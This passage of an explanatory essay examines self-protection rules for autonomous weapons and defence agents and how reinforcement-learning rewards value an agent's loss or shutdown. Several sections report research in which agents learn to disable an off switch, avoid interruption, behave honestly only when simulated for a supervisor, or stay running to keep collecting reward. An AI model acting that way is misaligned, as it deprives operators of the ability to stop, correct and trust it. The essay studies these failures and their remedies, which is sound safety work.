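The owner's legal position is also stronger when losing the boat would expose people to attack. Force that saves the boat may also save sailors if the boat is the last defense between an attacker and a crewed ship, but only the boat is at stake when it is surveying the seabed alone. A single permission for the boat to "defend itself" doesn't distinguish these cases. An owner who wants to avoid the dispute can allow lethal force only when people are in danger, and otherwise have the boat evade or withdraw, or let it be lost.

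### The Patriot shoot-down of 2003

In its discussion of the revised directive, Breaking Defense recalls that Patriot launchers fired in error in 2003. In one case, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet after classifying it as a missile that threatened the battery. In trying to protect itself, the battery destroyed part of the coalition forces it was there to protect.

The Tornado case shows that the owner of a battery has to count the battery's false alarms as well as the attacks it stops. False alarms can outnumber real attacks even when the classifier is good. The case doesn't show that a battery should never protect itself, since one that lets every missile through will soon be unable to protect anyone.

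Suppose that one in every 1,000 objects a battery tracks is a missile aimed at the battery and the rest are friendly aircraft. Suppose also that the software recognises 99% of the missiles and mislabels only 1% of the aircraft. Among 100,000 objects there will be 100 missiles, of which the software flags 99. It will also flag 999 of the 99,900 aircraft. When the alarm sounds, the chance that the object is really a missile is

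$$\frac{99}{99 + 999} \approx 0.09$$

A battery that fired at every alarm would therefore shoot at ten friendly aircraft for each missile. If the enemy were firing heavily and one object in ten were a missile, about 92% of the same software's alarms would be correct. A test on equal numbers of missiles and aircraft would put that figure at 99%. The owner can't judge a self-protection rule from the software's error rates alone, because the share of false alarms also depends on how many of the objects in the sky are missiles.

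Human supervision is a weak safeguard if the supervisor sees only the software's label. An operator who has seconds to decide, and whose own life depends on the battery, has strong reason to believe an alarm. A second source of evidence, such as a flight plan or a radar elsewhere, would help more. If the threat is a missile that homes in on radar signals, the battery could also switch off its radar or move. That would leave a gap in cover but would not kill a friendly crew by mistake.

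The 2023 directive makes this problem harder in one respect, because it no longer requires the supervisor to be in the same place as the weapon. Breaking Defense points out that a weapon may therefore still fire after the network has failed, when the remote operator cannot see what is happening or give orders. This could save lives if an enemy jams the network just before a missile attack, but it could also kill people if the system makes a mistake.

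### Choosing targets and the certainty required

A self-protection rule first has to specify what the boat may shoot at. "Equipment" is too broad, because it includes crewed craft. It is more useful to separate objects that are certainly empty, such as torpedoes and small drones, from objects that may have people on board. Suppose that destroying a harmless drone by mistake carries a penalty of 5 points. With $s$ at 0.5 and $L$ at 20, the formula allows the boat to fire when it is only 33% sure that the drone is hostile. The boat can then protect itself vigorously against many of the cheapest attacks without endangering anyone, provided it also considers where its bullets will land.

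This division requires separate estimates of whether an object is hostile and whether it is empty. A boat that is 95% sure a craft is hostile but cannot tell whether anyone is aboard should apply the stricter standard. As the Tornado case shows, applying the permissive rule to a misidentified object can kill people.

The rule then has to set how certain the boat must be in each case, and the boat's estimates have to be calibrated. If it reports 95% certainty on 200 occasions, about 190 of the craft should turn out to be hostile. A boat that is calibrated in a busy harbour may be badly overconfident in a quiet one, where almost every craft is innocent, so the owner has to check the estimates where the boat will work. Warnings can improve the estimates, because a craft that turns away at the sound of a siren is probably harmless, and one that speeds up probably isn't.

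### Deciding who authorises force

Public statements about US policy on autonomous weapons can be misleading. A Defense Department official told NOTUS that, under the Pentagon's directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official whose job in 2022 was to update the directive, had already called this a myth. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) explains that people often cite a requirement for a human in the loop that doesn't exist. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves the owner to decide what is appropriate.

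The rules should depend largely on how much time there is to respond. A craft moving at 20 metres per second, or about 39 knots, takes 50 seconds to cover a kilometre. If an operator can look at the camera and decide within 15 seconds, the defending boat can ask permission before it fires. If a missile will arrive within five seconds of detection, there is no time to ask, so the owner has to decide in advance whether to allow automatic fire. Allowing it against missiles does not justify allowing it against slower boats.

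The rule also needs a default for when the boat loses contact. The 2012 text had one for semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets an operator has selected. If such a weapon was on an uncrewed platform and communications failed, it could not select new targets on its own. The matching paragraph of the 2023 text omits this condition. The 2012 condition is still a good default against anything that may carry people, but if it covered every target, an enemy could keep the boat from firing at new targets by jamming its radio. An owner could reasonably let the boat keep firing at incoming torpedoes and drones while it is out of contact, and require it to evade everything else.

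An AI supplier may also object to some uses of force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in early 2026 the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic, which had refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. The June memorandum then told national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially alter an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge or approval. Before deployment, an owner needs to know whether the supplier's terms or the model's training rule out the force that the plan relies on.

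### Deciding when to withdraw or accept loss

If the boat isn't allowed to fire and can't escape, it will sometimes sink. The owner should say so in advance, because operators who expect blame for a lost boat will look for reasons to let it shoot. The rule should state the current value of $L$, how far from the ship the boat may retreat, and who may order it to stay and be lost. Arkin gives that last decision to the commanding officer. If the boat could be out of contact, the officer has to decide before the mission, for instance by ordering the boat to hold its position whenever a craft comes within 200 metres of the ship.

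The rule should also limit where the boat may go. Otherwise the boat can create its own emergencies, like Kallenborn's robot dog among the tanks. If it strays into a fishing ground and vessels crowd around it, it should leave, even if that means abandoning its equipment. Its permission to use force to protect itself could lapse automatically outside the assigned area, except against objects that certainly have no one aboard.

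A network agent needs the same decisions in a different form, and the directive provides none of them. Its permitted targets might be its own host and credentials. If it suspects that an attacker is taking control, it could isolate that host, give up its access rights and ask for a clean copy to replace it. It would need a person's approval to disconnect any machine that others rely on, such as the computers on a hospital ward, and it would not be allowed to touch machines outside the owner's network. If nobody answers its request for approval, the agent should let itself be shut down rather than cut off the ward to protect itself. It may still have to isolate a ward computer to stop an attack from spreading to other patients' records, but that decision should depend on the danger to the patients, and the agent's survival should count only so far as it helps to protect them.

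## Accounting for shutdown and loss in the training objective

An owner may value a patrol boat at 20 points, but that figure isn't part of the reward the boat's agent is trained to maximise. In training, losing the boat deprives the agent only of its continuation value, the reward it could expect from continuing to operate. The agent becomes too cautious if this value is too high and reckless if it is negative.

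### How training puts a price on the boat

Suppose that blocking a hostile craft earns the boat 30 points and carries a 0.5 chance of sinking it, while staying clear earns nothing and is safe. Let $K$ be the boat's continuation value if it survives. Staying clear is worth $K$ and blocking is worth $30 + 0.5K$, so blocking gives the higher return only when

$$30 > 0.5\,K$$

This is the owner's break-even rule with $K$ in place of $L$. The boat blocks if $K$ is below 60, whatever the owner thinks the boat is worth.

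For a constant reward $r$ per step, $K = r/(1-\gamma)$, as in the earlier patrol example, so a change to $r$ or $\gamma$ can reverse the decision:

| Reward per step | $\gamma$ | $K$ | Staying clear | Blocking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.99 | 100 | 100 | 80 | Holds back |
| +1 | 0.95 | 20 | 20 | 40 | Blocks |
| −1 | 0.99 | −100 | −100 | −20 | Blocks, but sinking is attractive |

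An owner with an $L$ of 20 wants the boat to block in all three cases. But if the boat is penalized at every step, it could get a better score, 0, by ramming a pier and sinking immediately.

The sign of the rewards matters only because the episode can end early. In an exercise of fixed length, adding 2 points to every step changes no decision, since every policy collects the same bonus. If the boat can sink, the same addition changes $K$ from −100 to 100, and training that favored getting the boat destroyed now favors holding back.

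These effects come from the way training software handles the end of an episode. Q-learning, a common training method, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step it moves the estimate towards a target. *ReBound* (2026), a paper on training agents to drive fast, gives the standard target when a collision ends the episode:

$$y = r + \gamma\,(1-c)\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

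Here $s'$ is the next state, and $c$ is 1 after a collision and 0 otherwise. The factor $(1-c)$ removes all value after a collision, so being wrecked is worth exactly zero. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) concluded more generally in *AI Safety Gridworlds* that if being shut down means a return of 0, an agent can gain by preventing shutdown or by causing it, unless its expected future reward is also zero.

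Engineers can correct an overcautious boat by lowering $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.95, but this also makes it short-sighted. A reward 50 steps away then counts for only 8% of its value, so the boat gains little by surviving for a second attack later that night. Alternatively, they can keep $\gamma$ at 0.99 and subtract 0.8 points from the reward at every step, which brings $K$ down to 20, the owner's figure. But $K$ varies from moment to moment. During a heavy attack the boat expects more penalties, so $K$ may turn negative just when the owner most needs the boat to stay afloat. The engineers would also have to redo the calculation whenever they changed any other reward.

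### Survival bias in rewards learned from experts

Engineers sometimes have the agent learn its reward from recordings of human experts. In adversarial imitation learning, a network called the discriminator estimates the probability $D$ that an action came from an expert. The agent gets a higher reward for actions that the discriminator wrongly classifies as an expert's.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed that the formula for turning the discriminator's output $D$ into a reward can shape behaviour regardless of what the experts did. One common formula, $-\log(1-D)$, is always positive, so each extra step adds reward and the agent may go round in circles to avoid finishing. Another, $\log D$, is always negative, so the agent gets a higher total reward by ending the episode quickly. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral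 reward functions* (2020) calls these effects survival bias and termination bias.

To show how strong the effect was, Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator at 0.5 for every action, so that it carried no information about the experts. With the positive formula, a simulated hopping robot still reached about a third of the expert's score, because falling would have ended the reward. The same formula failed completely on a robot arm that had to reach a block as fast as possible, even with 600 human demonstrations. A survival bias can therefore look like skill on tasks that mostly require staying alive. A boat trained this way might do well on quiet patrols but keep its distance during an attack.

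A reward formula that allows both positive and negative values isn't enough to fix this. Early in training, the discriminator easily tells the learner from the expert, so most rewards are negative and agents often learn to end the episode. Tasks that can end in either success or death are especially vulnerable. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) warns that excessive penalties may push an agent towards whichever ending is closer.

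The remedy in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* is to add an artificial state that the agent enters when the episode ends, and to have the discriminator score that state too. If the learned reward for that state is $r_a$ per step, ending the episode is worth an extra $\gamma r_a/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ that is 99 times $r_a$, so a small error in the score becomes a large error in the value of sinking. Kostrikov and colleagues found that using this formula directly was much less stable than letting the agent learn the value step by step. The remedy also needs recordings in which human operators sacrifice a boat. Without them, the discriminator will mark sinking as something experts don't do, even when losing the boat saves the ship.

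Engineers can check for the problem with a simple test from *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks. The test has three states, and the agent can either keep moving between two of them or end the episode. Every reward is +1 in one version and −1 in the other. A sound algorithm learns to keep going in the first version and stop in the second, while a biased one does well in only one version.

### Low reserves and short missions

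So far, sinking has been a single event with a fixed probability. Many defenders instead run down a reserve, such as armour, ammunition or the owner's patience with false alarms. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) study this with a survival bandit in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with uncertain payoffs. In the survival version, each payoff is added to a budget $b$, and the agent stops for good if the budget reaches zero.

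The budget can't fall below zero, so the agent never bears the part of a loss that exceeds it. If $R(Y)$ is the true reward for an outcome $Y$, the agent maximises a clipped reward instead:

$$\tilde{R}(Y,b) = \max(-b,\; R(Y))$$

The value of having budget $b$ at time $t$ then has two parts:

$$v_t(b) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\tilde{R}(Y,b)]}_{\text{limited liability}} + \underbrace{\sum_{b'>0} P(b' \mid b)\, v_{t+1}(b')}_{\text{survival}}$$

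Limited liability encourages risk because the agent gets all of a large gain but bears only part of a large loss. The survival term counts future rewards only if the agent has some budget left to collect them, which encourages caution.

In the paper's main example, an AI assistant chooses how to answer a user who will leave if their accumulated satisfaction drops to zero. A satisfied user is worth 10 points, a neutral one 1, a dissatisfied one −20, and a severely dissatisfied one −100.

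| Answer | Possible results | True expected reward | Clipped reward at budget 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | Neutral for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% satisfied, 10% dissatisfied | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed answer | 95% satisfied, 5% very dissatisfied | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer is best for the user. But with one round left and a budget of 10, the assistant can lose only 10 points from either kind of failure. The very detailed answer is then worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9 points, and the assistant chooses it.

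With many rounds left, the same low budget leads to the opposite behaviour. If the rest of the conversation is worth 1,000 points, a 5% chance of ending it means an expected loss of 50 points, far more than the 8 points the detailed answer gains over a question in the current round. In the paper's calculations, an assistant with low satisfaction stopped choosing the risky answer somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds. It asked safe questions instead, slowly building the user's trust. Once its budget was comfortably above 20, it could survive an ordinary failure and eventually settled on the moderate answer.

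The theorems generalise this pattern. With a large enough budget, the agent simply picks the action with the best true average, and the budget it needs for this shrinks as the end approaches. With a small budget close to the end, it favours actions with large possible gains and disregards how bad the losses could be. For longer horizons, let $\beta$ be the amount by which the safest action improves the chance of surviving the next step, and $\varepsilon$ the immediate reward given up by choosing it. Let $\bar{v}$ and $\underline{v}$ be the highest and lowest future values across all possible budgets. The agent is certain to choose safety when

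$$\beta\,\bar{v} \;\ge\; \varepsilon + (\bar{v} - \underline{v})$$

A longer mission raises $\bar{v}$, usually by more than it raises the gap between good and bad budgets. If the mission is long enough, even a tiny improvement in the chance of survival outweighs the reward given up for it. The same software could therefore make a badly damaged boat timid at the start of a long deployment and reckless on its last night.

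Jarne Ornia and colleagues also tested five language models on a coin game. The player starts with $1. A silver coin always pays $1, while a gold coin wins or loses $10 with equal probability, and the game stops if the money runs out. Over three rounds, starting with gold gives an expected final sum of about $6.88, against $6.50 for silver, because a player with $1 can lose only that $1. Three reasoning models, OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose gold when told to think for as long as they needed, but silver when told to answer quickly. Two models without extended reasoning also chose silver. With ten rounds to play, all five chose silver. The test used only a handful of prompts, and newer models have since overtaken these five, but the results suggest that better planning can make a defender more willing to gamble when its owner will bear the losses.

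Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude that punishing the bad outcome more heavily doesn't help. Raising the penalty for severe dissatisfaction from 100 to 1,000 has no effect at a budget of 10, because both values are clipped to 10. The designer instead has to make a safe alternative more attractive, which is possible only if the safe action leads to outcomes that the risky one never produces. In the one-round example, a neutral result would have to be worth more than 9 points. The bonus for the safe alternative must also disappear once the budget recovers, or the assistant will keep asking questions indefinitely without answering any.

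This conclusion is too strong for most trained defenders because it assumes that every penalty comes out of the agent's own budget. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer can subtract 1,000 points on the boat's last step, and the Q-learning target will include the full penalty. Limited liability is still a problem for losses that occur after that step. If the enemy recovers secrets from the wreck, for example, the return omits that loss unless somebody adds it to the final reward.

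Another remedy is to lengthen the planning horizon until the safe action becomes the best one. This requires more computation, and too long a horizon makes the agent hold back. The model assumes a single resource and an agent that knows all the probabilities, so it is more useful for predicting the direction of an error than for choosing an exact horizon.

### Learning the wrong lesson from a shutdown

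Operators often stop a machine to protect it, and the machine can learn to avoid the work it was doing. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying them in from outside. It rains half the time, and when the robot is outside in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it in. Going outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner considers the outdoor work more important.

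Orseau and Armstrong want the robot to act as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. They treat an interruption as a temporary override of the robot's actions instead of an event in its environment. Whether this works depends on the learning algorithm. Q-learning's target uses the best action available in the next state:

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

An alternative called Sarsa uses the action $a'$ that actually came next:

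$$r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')$$

When the operator forces a stop, Sarsa counts the stop as the next action and lowers its estimate of the value of going outside. Q-learning still counts carrying the box, even though the robot never did it. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning avoids this bias and that Sarsa does not. Their modified version, Safe Sarsa, avoids it by counting an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the forced one. The proofs require interruptions to be random and to let the robot keep trying every action. Orseau and Armstrong were unsure whether methods that search directly for a good policy could be fixed as easily.

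That gap is significant because developers now train most language-model agents with methods that adjust the policy directly. In an early test, Leike and colleagues built a small grid world in which a corridor had a 50% chance of stopping the agent, and a button off the direct route disabled the interruption. A2C, which adjusts its policy directly, learned to press the button. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, was indifferent to the interruptions only after the researchers changed the code so that it learned from the action imposed on it rather than the one it had proposed. How engineers record a shutdown matters just as much. If they log it as the end of the episode, the factor $(1-c)$ removes all later value, and even Q-learning will learn to avoid shutdown.

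Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, found a serious drawback to ignoring interruptions. They compared four algorithms on the off-switch task and a task in which drinking whisky gives a small immediate reward but makes many later moves random. Q-learning and a variant of Safe Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky. Ordinary Sarsa and an evolution strategy, which keeps whichever policies score best, avoided the whisky but disabled the off switch. No algorithm distinguished changes a supervisor made to its actions from changes caused by damage, so each took both into account or neither.

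An attacker who takes control of a network defender replaces its actions with others. An agent trained to ignore such changes therefore has no reason to avoid an infected file. To make the agent ignore an operator's stop but still avoid being hijacked, the designer can record the stop as an override and the hijacking as part of the environment. This requires simulating hijackings in training and labelling them correctly.

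Langlois and Everitt also tested a supervisor that ran each policy in simulation and aborted the real task if the policy cheated there. The evolution strategy learned to behave honestly in simulation and cheat in the real task. Q-learning cheated in both and lost points when the supervisor stopped it. Langlois and Everitt say the lower-scoring agents are arguably preferable because their faults are visible.

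Stopping an agent only when it behaves badly can still teach it too much caution. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) simulated a lander with an emergency stop that triggered when it descended too fast near the ground. An agent trained only to avoid stops learned to avoid the ground altogether. Similarly, a patrol boat whose supervisor stops it for approaching other craft too fast might learn never to approach any.

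Pronovost and colleagues propose a method that starts from a policy with some prior knowledge of the task. It subtracts a point for each stop but also penalises large departures from that policy. The lander then completed its landings, and the method gave consistent improvements even when stops were rare or uninformative. However, it needs a reasonable starting policy. If the original boat already holds back, penalising stops will not make it bolder.

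### Survival as a means and as an end

In all these cases, survival is valuable because it lets the agent collect other rewards. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you are dead". A boat trained this way will still sacrifice itself if that earns more reward than everything it could do later. Rewarding the boat simply for being afloat makes survival an end in itself, and the boat may then preserve itself even when it has nothing left to guard.

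A designer can deliberately reward an agent for surviving by adding a survival bonus. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) explains how this can also happen by accident when a reward is learned from human choices. In a common method, people compare two short recordings of an agent and pick the better one. The software treats each choice as a judgment of only what happens in the recordings, but people also consider what is likely to happen next. A reviewer might prefer a boat that kept its distance over one that sank while blocking, because the surviving boat can guard the ship tomorrow. The software then rewards staying afloat for its own sake, although the reviewer valued it only for what it made possible.

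Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps and choose according to long-term prospects, this confusion is complete, and the learned reward equals the long-term value of each state plus a constant. If people compare longer recordings, the learned reward is a mixture of the actual reward and long-term value.

Even a little confusion can be disastrous, as a model with three states shows. A waiting state pays nothing, and each attempt to leave it succeeds with a small probability $\varepsilon$. Success leads to a preparatory state that costs 1 point per step. From there, one more move reaches the goal, which pays $M$ points and returns the agent to waiting. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and $M$ is 20, an agent that always moves on averages

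$$\frac{\varepsilon(M-1)}{1+2\varepsilon} = \frac{0.19}{1.02} \approx 0.19$$

points per step. Now suppose the learned reward gives the preparatory state +1 instead of −1. Staying there appears to earn 1 point per step, while continuing to the goal appears to earn only about 0.21. The agent stays in preparation forever and really earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

This happens when the goal is rarely available and the agent can stay in a useful preparatory state indefinitely. Guard duty fits that description, because attacks on a harbour are rare but a boat can be afloat and ready every night. Marklund and colleagues point to a similar failure in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent trained on a learned reward climbed a ladder towards a key and then stayed on the top rung.

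Marklund and colleagues also apply the argument to shutdown. If people want an agent to shut down, a learned reward model may reward it for steps towards doing so. The agent could then stay on indefinitely to keep taking those steps. This case is hypothetical, and it is weaker evidence than the game. Still, the mechanism requires only a reward model that rewards progress towards shutdown as if it were success, and the agent doesn't have to want to live.

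Engineers can simulate the last night of a mission to test whether survival is only a means to reward for the boat. If it is, $K$ is zero because no reward remains to be collected, and the boat should block. If the boat still stays clear, its training may have attached reward to survival itself, or the boat may have failed to detect that the mission is ending. The test works only if the boat receives the remaining time as an input.

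The most direct fix is to reward only what the owner ultimately wants, such as the ship's safety. But successes are then so rare that training may take far too long. Potential-based shaping can shorten training by adding intermediate rewards that, under certain conditions, don't change which policy is best.

### Pricing loss without making the agent indifferent

Engineers can also give the boat a final reward when it sinks, to correct for the continuation value $K$ that it loses. If sinking costs the owner $L$, a final reward of $K - L$ makes the boat's loss $L$ as well. If $K$ is 100 and $L$ is 20, the boat receives 80 points for sinking. Blocking is then worth 30 + 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 80 = 120, and staying clear is worth 100. If $K$ is −100 and $L$ is still 20, the final reward is −120, so blocking is worth −80 and staying clear is worth −100. Blocking is better by 20 points in both cases,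 which is the owner's true margin of a 30-point gain minus an expected loss of 10.

This adapts Armstrong's 2015 proposal to compensate an agent for interruptions so that they don't bias its learning. The compensation can also depend on how the agent's operation ends. The agent could receive exactly $K$ when its operator switches it off, so that it gains nothing by resisting or inviting shutdown. It could receive $K - L$ when an attacker destroys it, and much less when an attacker takes control of it.

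$K$ is difficult to estimate because it has to be estimated in every state while the policy is still changing. If $L$ is 20 and the estimate is 30 points too high, the final reward is worth 10 points more than survival, so training rewards the boat for sinking itself on a quiet night. If the estimate is too low, the boat becomes too cautious. Engineers therefore need accurate estimates when $L$ is small, as it typically is for the cheap boats that owners most want to risk.

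Making the agent indifferent to its own loss is simpler. Training software often distinguishes termination from truncation, in which a recording stops but the software still counts the value that would have followed. If engineers label sinking as truncation, blocking is worth $30 + K$ and staying clear is worth $K$, so the boat always blocks. It would also block for a gain of 1 point at a 0.5 chance of sinking, even though an owner with an $L$ of 20 would lose an average of 10 points from that risk. When $L$ is 80, as it was for the boat that takes 120 nights to replace, an indifferent boat will still always make the 30-point block, even though doing so is a mistake.

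Other researchers want indifference because it could stop an agent from resisting its operators. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues on agents that have preferences only between histories of the same length. Such an agent may prefer one 100-step patrol to another but has no preference between a 100-step patrol and a 50-step one. Cullen and colleagues train agents in grid worlds to score highly on a measure called neutrality:

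$$-\sum_{l} P(l)\log_2 P(l)$$

Here $P(l)$ is the probability that the agent's policy leads to a history of length $l$. With two possible lengths, the score reaches its maximum of 1 when both are equally likely.

Training a defender to be neutral about when its run ends is sensible if the operator controls the shutdown button, but not if the enemy decides when the run ends. Suppose a boat can either let itself be sunk at step 50 or complete its patrol at step 100. Maximising neutrality would mean letting itself be sunk half the time, regardless of how scarce the boat was. The boat would also have no reason of its own to resist an attacker trying to switch it off. A defender should therefore be indifferent only to shutdowns that its owner has authorised, and it needs a reliable way to verify them. Otherwise, an attacker could disable it by forging the shutdown command.

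## Designing rewards for network-defence agents

An agent in CAGE 2 may lose more points by restoring a machine than by leaving an attacker on it, so it can learn to hold back even though attackers can't destroy the agent or switch it off. Researchers have studied this by training many copies of an agent under different rewards and comparing how well each one defends.

### Two simulated networks

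*On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes the CAGE 2 competition and its entries. A factory needs the critical server, called the operational server, to run. The attacker begins each episode in full control of one user's machine. To take over another, it finds the machine, lists its services, exploits a weakness in one of them, and raises its access from an ordinary user's to an administrator's. Once it controls the operational server, it can disrupt the factory, which CAGE 2 calls an impact.

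The competition used three scripted attackers. B-line starts with the network layout and heads almost straight for the operational server. Meander starts without it and tries to take over every machine in one zone before moving to the next. Sleep does nothing. The defender can slow B-line and Meander with decoys, which take one step to set up and usually waste at least two of the attacker's steps. Claypoole and colleagues found that decoys block up to 94% of the exploits that would directly give an attacker privileged access.

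At each step the defender's reward is

$$R = -0.1\,(h-1) - s - b - 10\,m$$

Here $h$ is the number of ordinary machines on which the attacker has administrator access, and $s$ is the number of such servers. The value of $b$ is 1 if the defender restores a machine and 0 otherwise, and $m$ is 1 if the attacker achieves an impact. The formula subtracts 1 from $h$ because the defender can never clear the attacker's first machine.

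Yawning Titan is a simpler simulator that represents a network as a graph, with machines as nodes and the connections an attacker can move along as links. The defender can scan the network, restore a node or, in some versions, isolate a node or add a decoy. Users choose the network and the rewards. One earlier scheme subtracted 100 points if an attacker compromised a high-value machine and added 100 if the episode reached its full length. *Entity-based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2024) dropped both terms and used the share of machines free of attackers as the reward, so 2 compromised machines out of 10 gave a reward of 0.8.

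### When waiting scores better than restoring

In CAGE 2, restoring a user's machine costs 1 point and saves 0.1 for each step that the machine then stays clean. If it stays clean for $n$ steps, restoring gains

$$0.1\,n - 1$$

points compared with waiting, which is positive only if $n$ is more than 10. An attacker who already knows the machine may need just two steps to exploit it and regain administrator access. Restoring then loses 0.8 points. On a server, where the penalty is 1 point per step, the same two clean steps make restoring worth 2 − 1 = 1 point. The rewards therefore encourage the agent to give up users' machines and fight for the servers.

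This calculation leaves out the attacker's route. B-line has to pass through users' machines to reach the servers, so a defending agent that looks far enough ahead has a further reason to clear those machines. Whether agents learn this depends on their training.

Yawning Titan's standard rewards favour waiting even more. As Bates and colleagues summarise them, the agent gains 0.5 points for doing nothing and loses 1 for restoring a node, while compromised nodes carry no penalty until they exceed 30% of the network. With 15 of 50 machines compromised, doing nothing scores 0.5 and restoring one of them scores −1. The full scheme has other terms, but its description lists penalties that look sensible, so an owner who read only that might not notice that 15 machines can be compromised without penalty.

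### Early experiments with CAGE 2's penalties

In *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks (2023) used altered rewards to retrain the program that won CAGE 2, training each version 15 times. They scored every version with the original rewards over 100-step episodes, where a score closer to zero is better.

| Rewards used in training | Score against B-line | Score against Meander |
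|---|---|---|
| Original | −15.99 | −17.00 |
| All penalties divided by 10 | −15.95 | −43.70 |
| All penalties multiplied by 10 | −16.13 | −17.24 |
| Only the larger penalties multiplied by 10 | −15.68 | −42.21 |
| 0.1 points added for each penalty-free step | −15.46 | −17.01 |
| 1 point added for each penalty-free step | −15.85 | −17.21 |

Against B-line, none of the changes made much difference to the final score, although larger penalties sped up early learning. Against Meander, two versions failed badly. One multiplied the 1-point and 10-point penalties by 10 but left the 0.1-point penalty alone. If the penalty for restoring rose with the others, a user's machine would have had to stay clean for 100 steps, the whole episode, to offset it. That could explain the failure, but the other version did just as badly after dividing every penalty by 10, which left the ratios between them, and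 therefore the best policy, unchanged. Bates and colleagues think that version's rewards were too small to give the agent a clear signal.

They also worried that an agent earning points for penalty-free steps might game the reward, for example by not scanning machines that could be compromised. They found no sign of this.

A third experiment added curiosity, an internal reward for reaching situations that the agent can't yet predict. Curiosity had helped in earlier versions of CAGE, but here it made scores slightly worse and less consistent. It may have helped before by leading agents to strategies that exploited bugs, which the maintainers had since fixed. Fixing two bugs also lowered the winning program's score against B-line from −13.76 to −15.99 after retraining, a bigger change than any of the altered rewards made against that attacker.

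In *CybORG++*, Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024) later reported more bugs. Only certain exploits reliably triggered the penalty for a compromised machine, and on some machines the defender often failed to see an attack. An agent could therefore have learned to ignore some intrusions because they carried no penalty. Emerson and colleagues released a corrected version and a lightweight copy called MiniCAGE, which runs up to 1,000 times faster when simulating many networks at once.

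### Sparse and dense rewards compared

The 2023 experiments changed the numbers but kept the basic scheme, in which the agent loses points at almost every step of an attack. In 2026, Bates and colleagues compared such dense rewards with sparse ones, which score only a few situations. They tested five schemes in Yawning Titan and four of them in MiniCAGE:

| Scheme | Reward per step in Yawning Titan | Reward per step in MiniCAGE |
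|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | +1 if no machine is compromised | +1 if no machine is compromised and the attacker is still in the users' zone |
| Sparse negative | −1 if every machine is compromised | −1 for an impact on the operational server |
| Sparse positive-negative | Both of the above | Both of the above |
| Dense | −1 per compromised machine | Not tested |
| Dense with action charges | As above, minus 0.5 for a restore, 0.25 for a decoy and 0.1 for doing nothing | Standard CAGE 2 rewards |

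To score agents trained on different rewards by a common measure, Bates and colleagues count compromised machines both during and at the end of each step, and use the larger number. A count taken only at the end would miss a machine that the attacker takes and the defender restores within the same step, even though the attacker could have copied files in between.

The Yawning Titan experiments used networks of 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 machines arranged in a line. The attacker entered at a fixed point, attacked on 90% of steps and always succeeded. The attacker moved first in each step in some runs and the defender did in others. In the rest, the order alternated from a random start, so the attacker sometimes moved twice in a row. Each agent was trained from scratch 25 times for each setting, and every result was tested over 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. The main experiments used PPO, a popular method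 that adjusts the policy directly.

The table gives the average number of compromised machines, so lower is better. The worst-5% columns average only the worst 5% of results, a measure called conditional value at risk (CVaR).

| Scheme | Yawning Titan, all sizes | Worst 5% | Yawning Titan, 50 machines | MiniCAGE | Worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive-negative | 2.00 | 2.16 | 6.58 | 1.35 | 2.93 |
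| Sparse positive | 2.69 | 2.87 | 9.75 | 1.29 | 3.11 |
| Dense with action charges | 6.21 | 6.52 | 16.06 | 1.41 | 2.02 |
| Dense | 6.29 | 6.60 | 17.78 | – | – |
| Sparse negative | 10.29 | 10.90 | 26.76 | 2.77 | 3.64 |

In Yawning Titan, the two schemes that rewarded a clean network did far better than the rest. When the attacker moves first, the best possible average is 0.90 compromised machines, because the defender can only undo attacks that have already succeeded. With 50 machines, both schemes reached that optimum in all 25 training runs, while neither dense scheme reached it in any.

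Penalties for taking actions explain only part of the gap between dense and sparse rewards in Yawning Titan. When the attacker moved first, agents trained with the plain dense scheme, which has no such penalties, restored a machine on 88 of 100 steps, compared with 81 under the dense scheme that penalises actions. They also averaged fewer compromised machines, at 4.13 compared with 5.65. Agents trained with either of the two successful sparse schemes averaged 0.90 under the same conditions.

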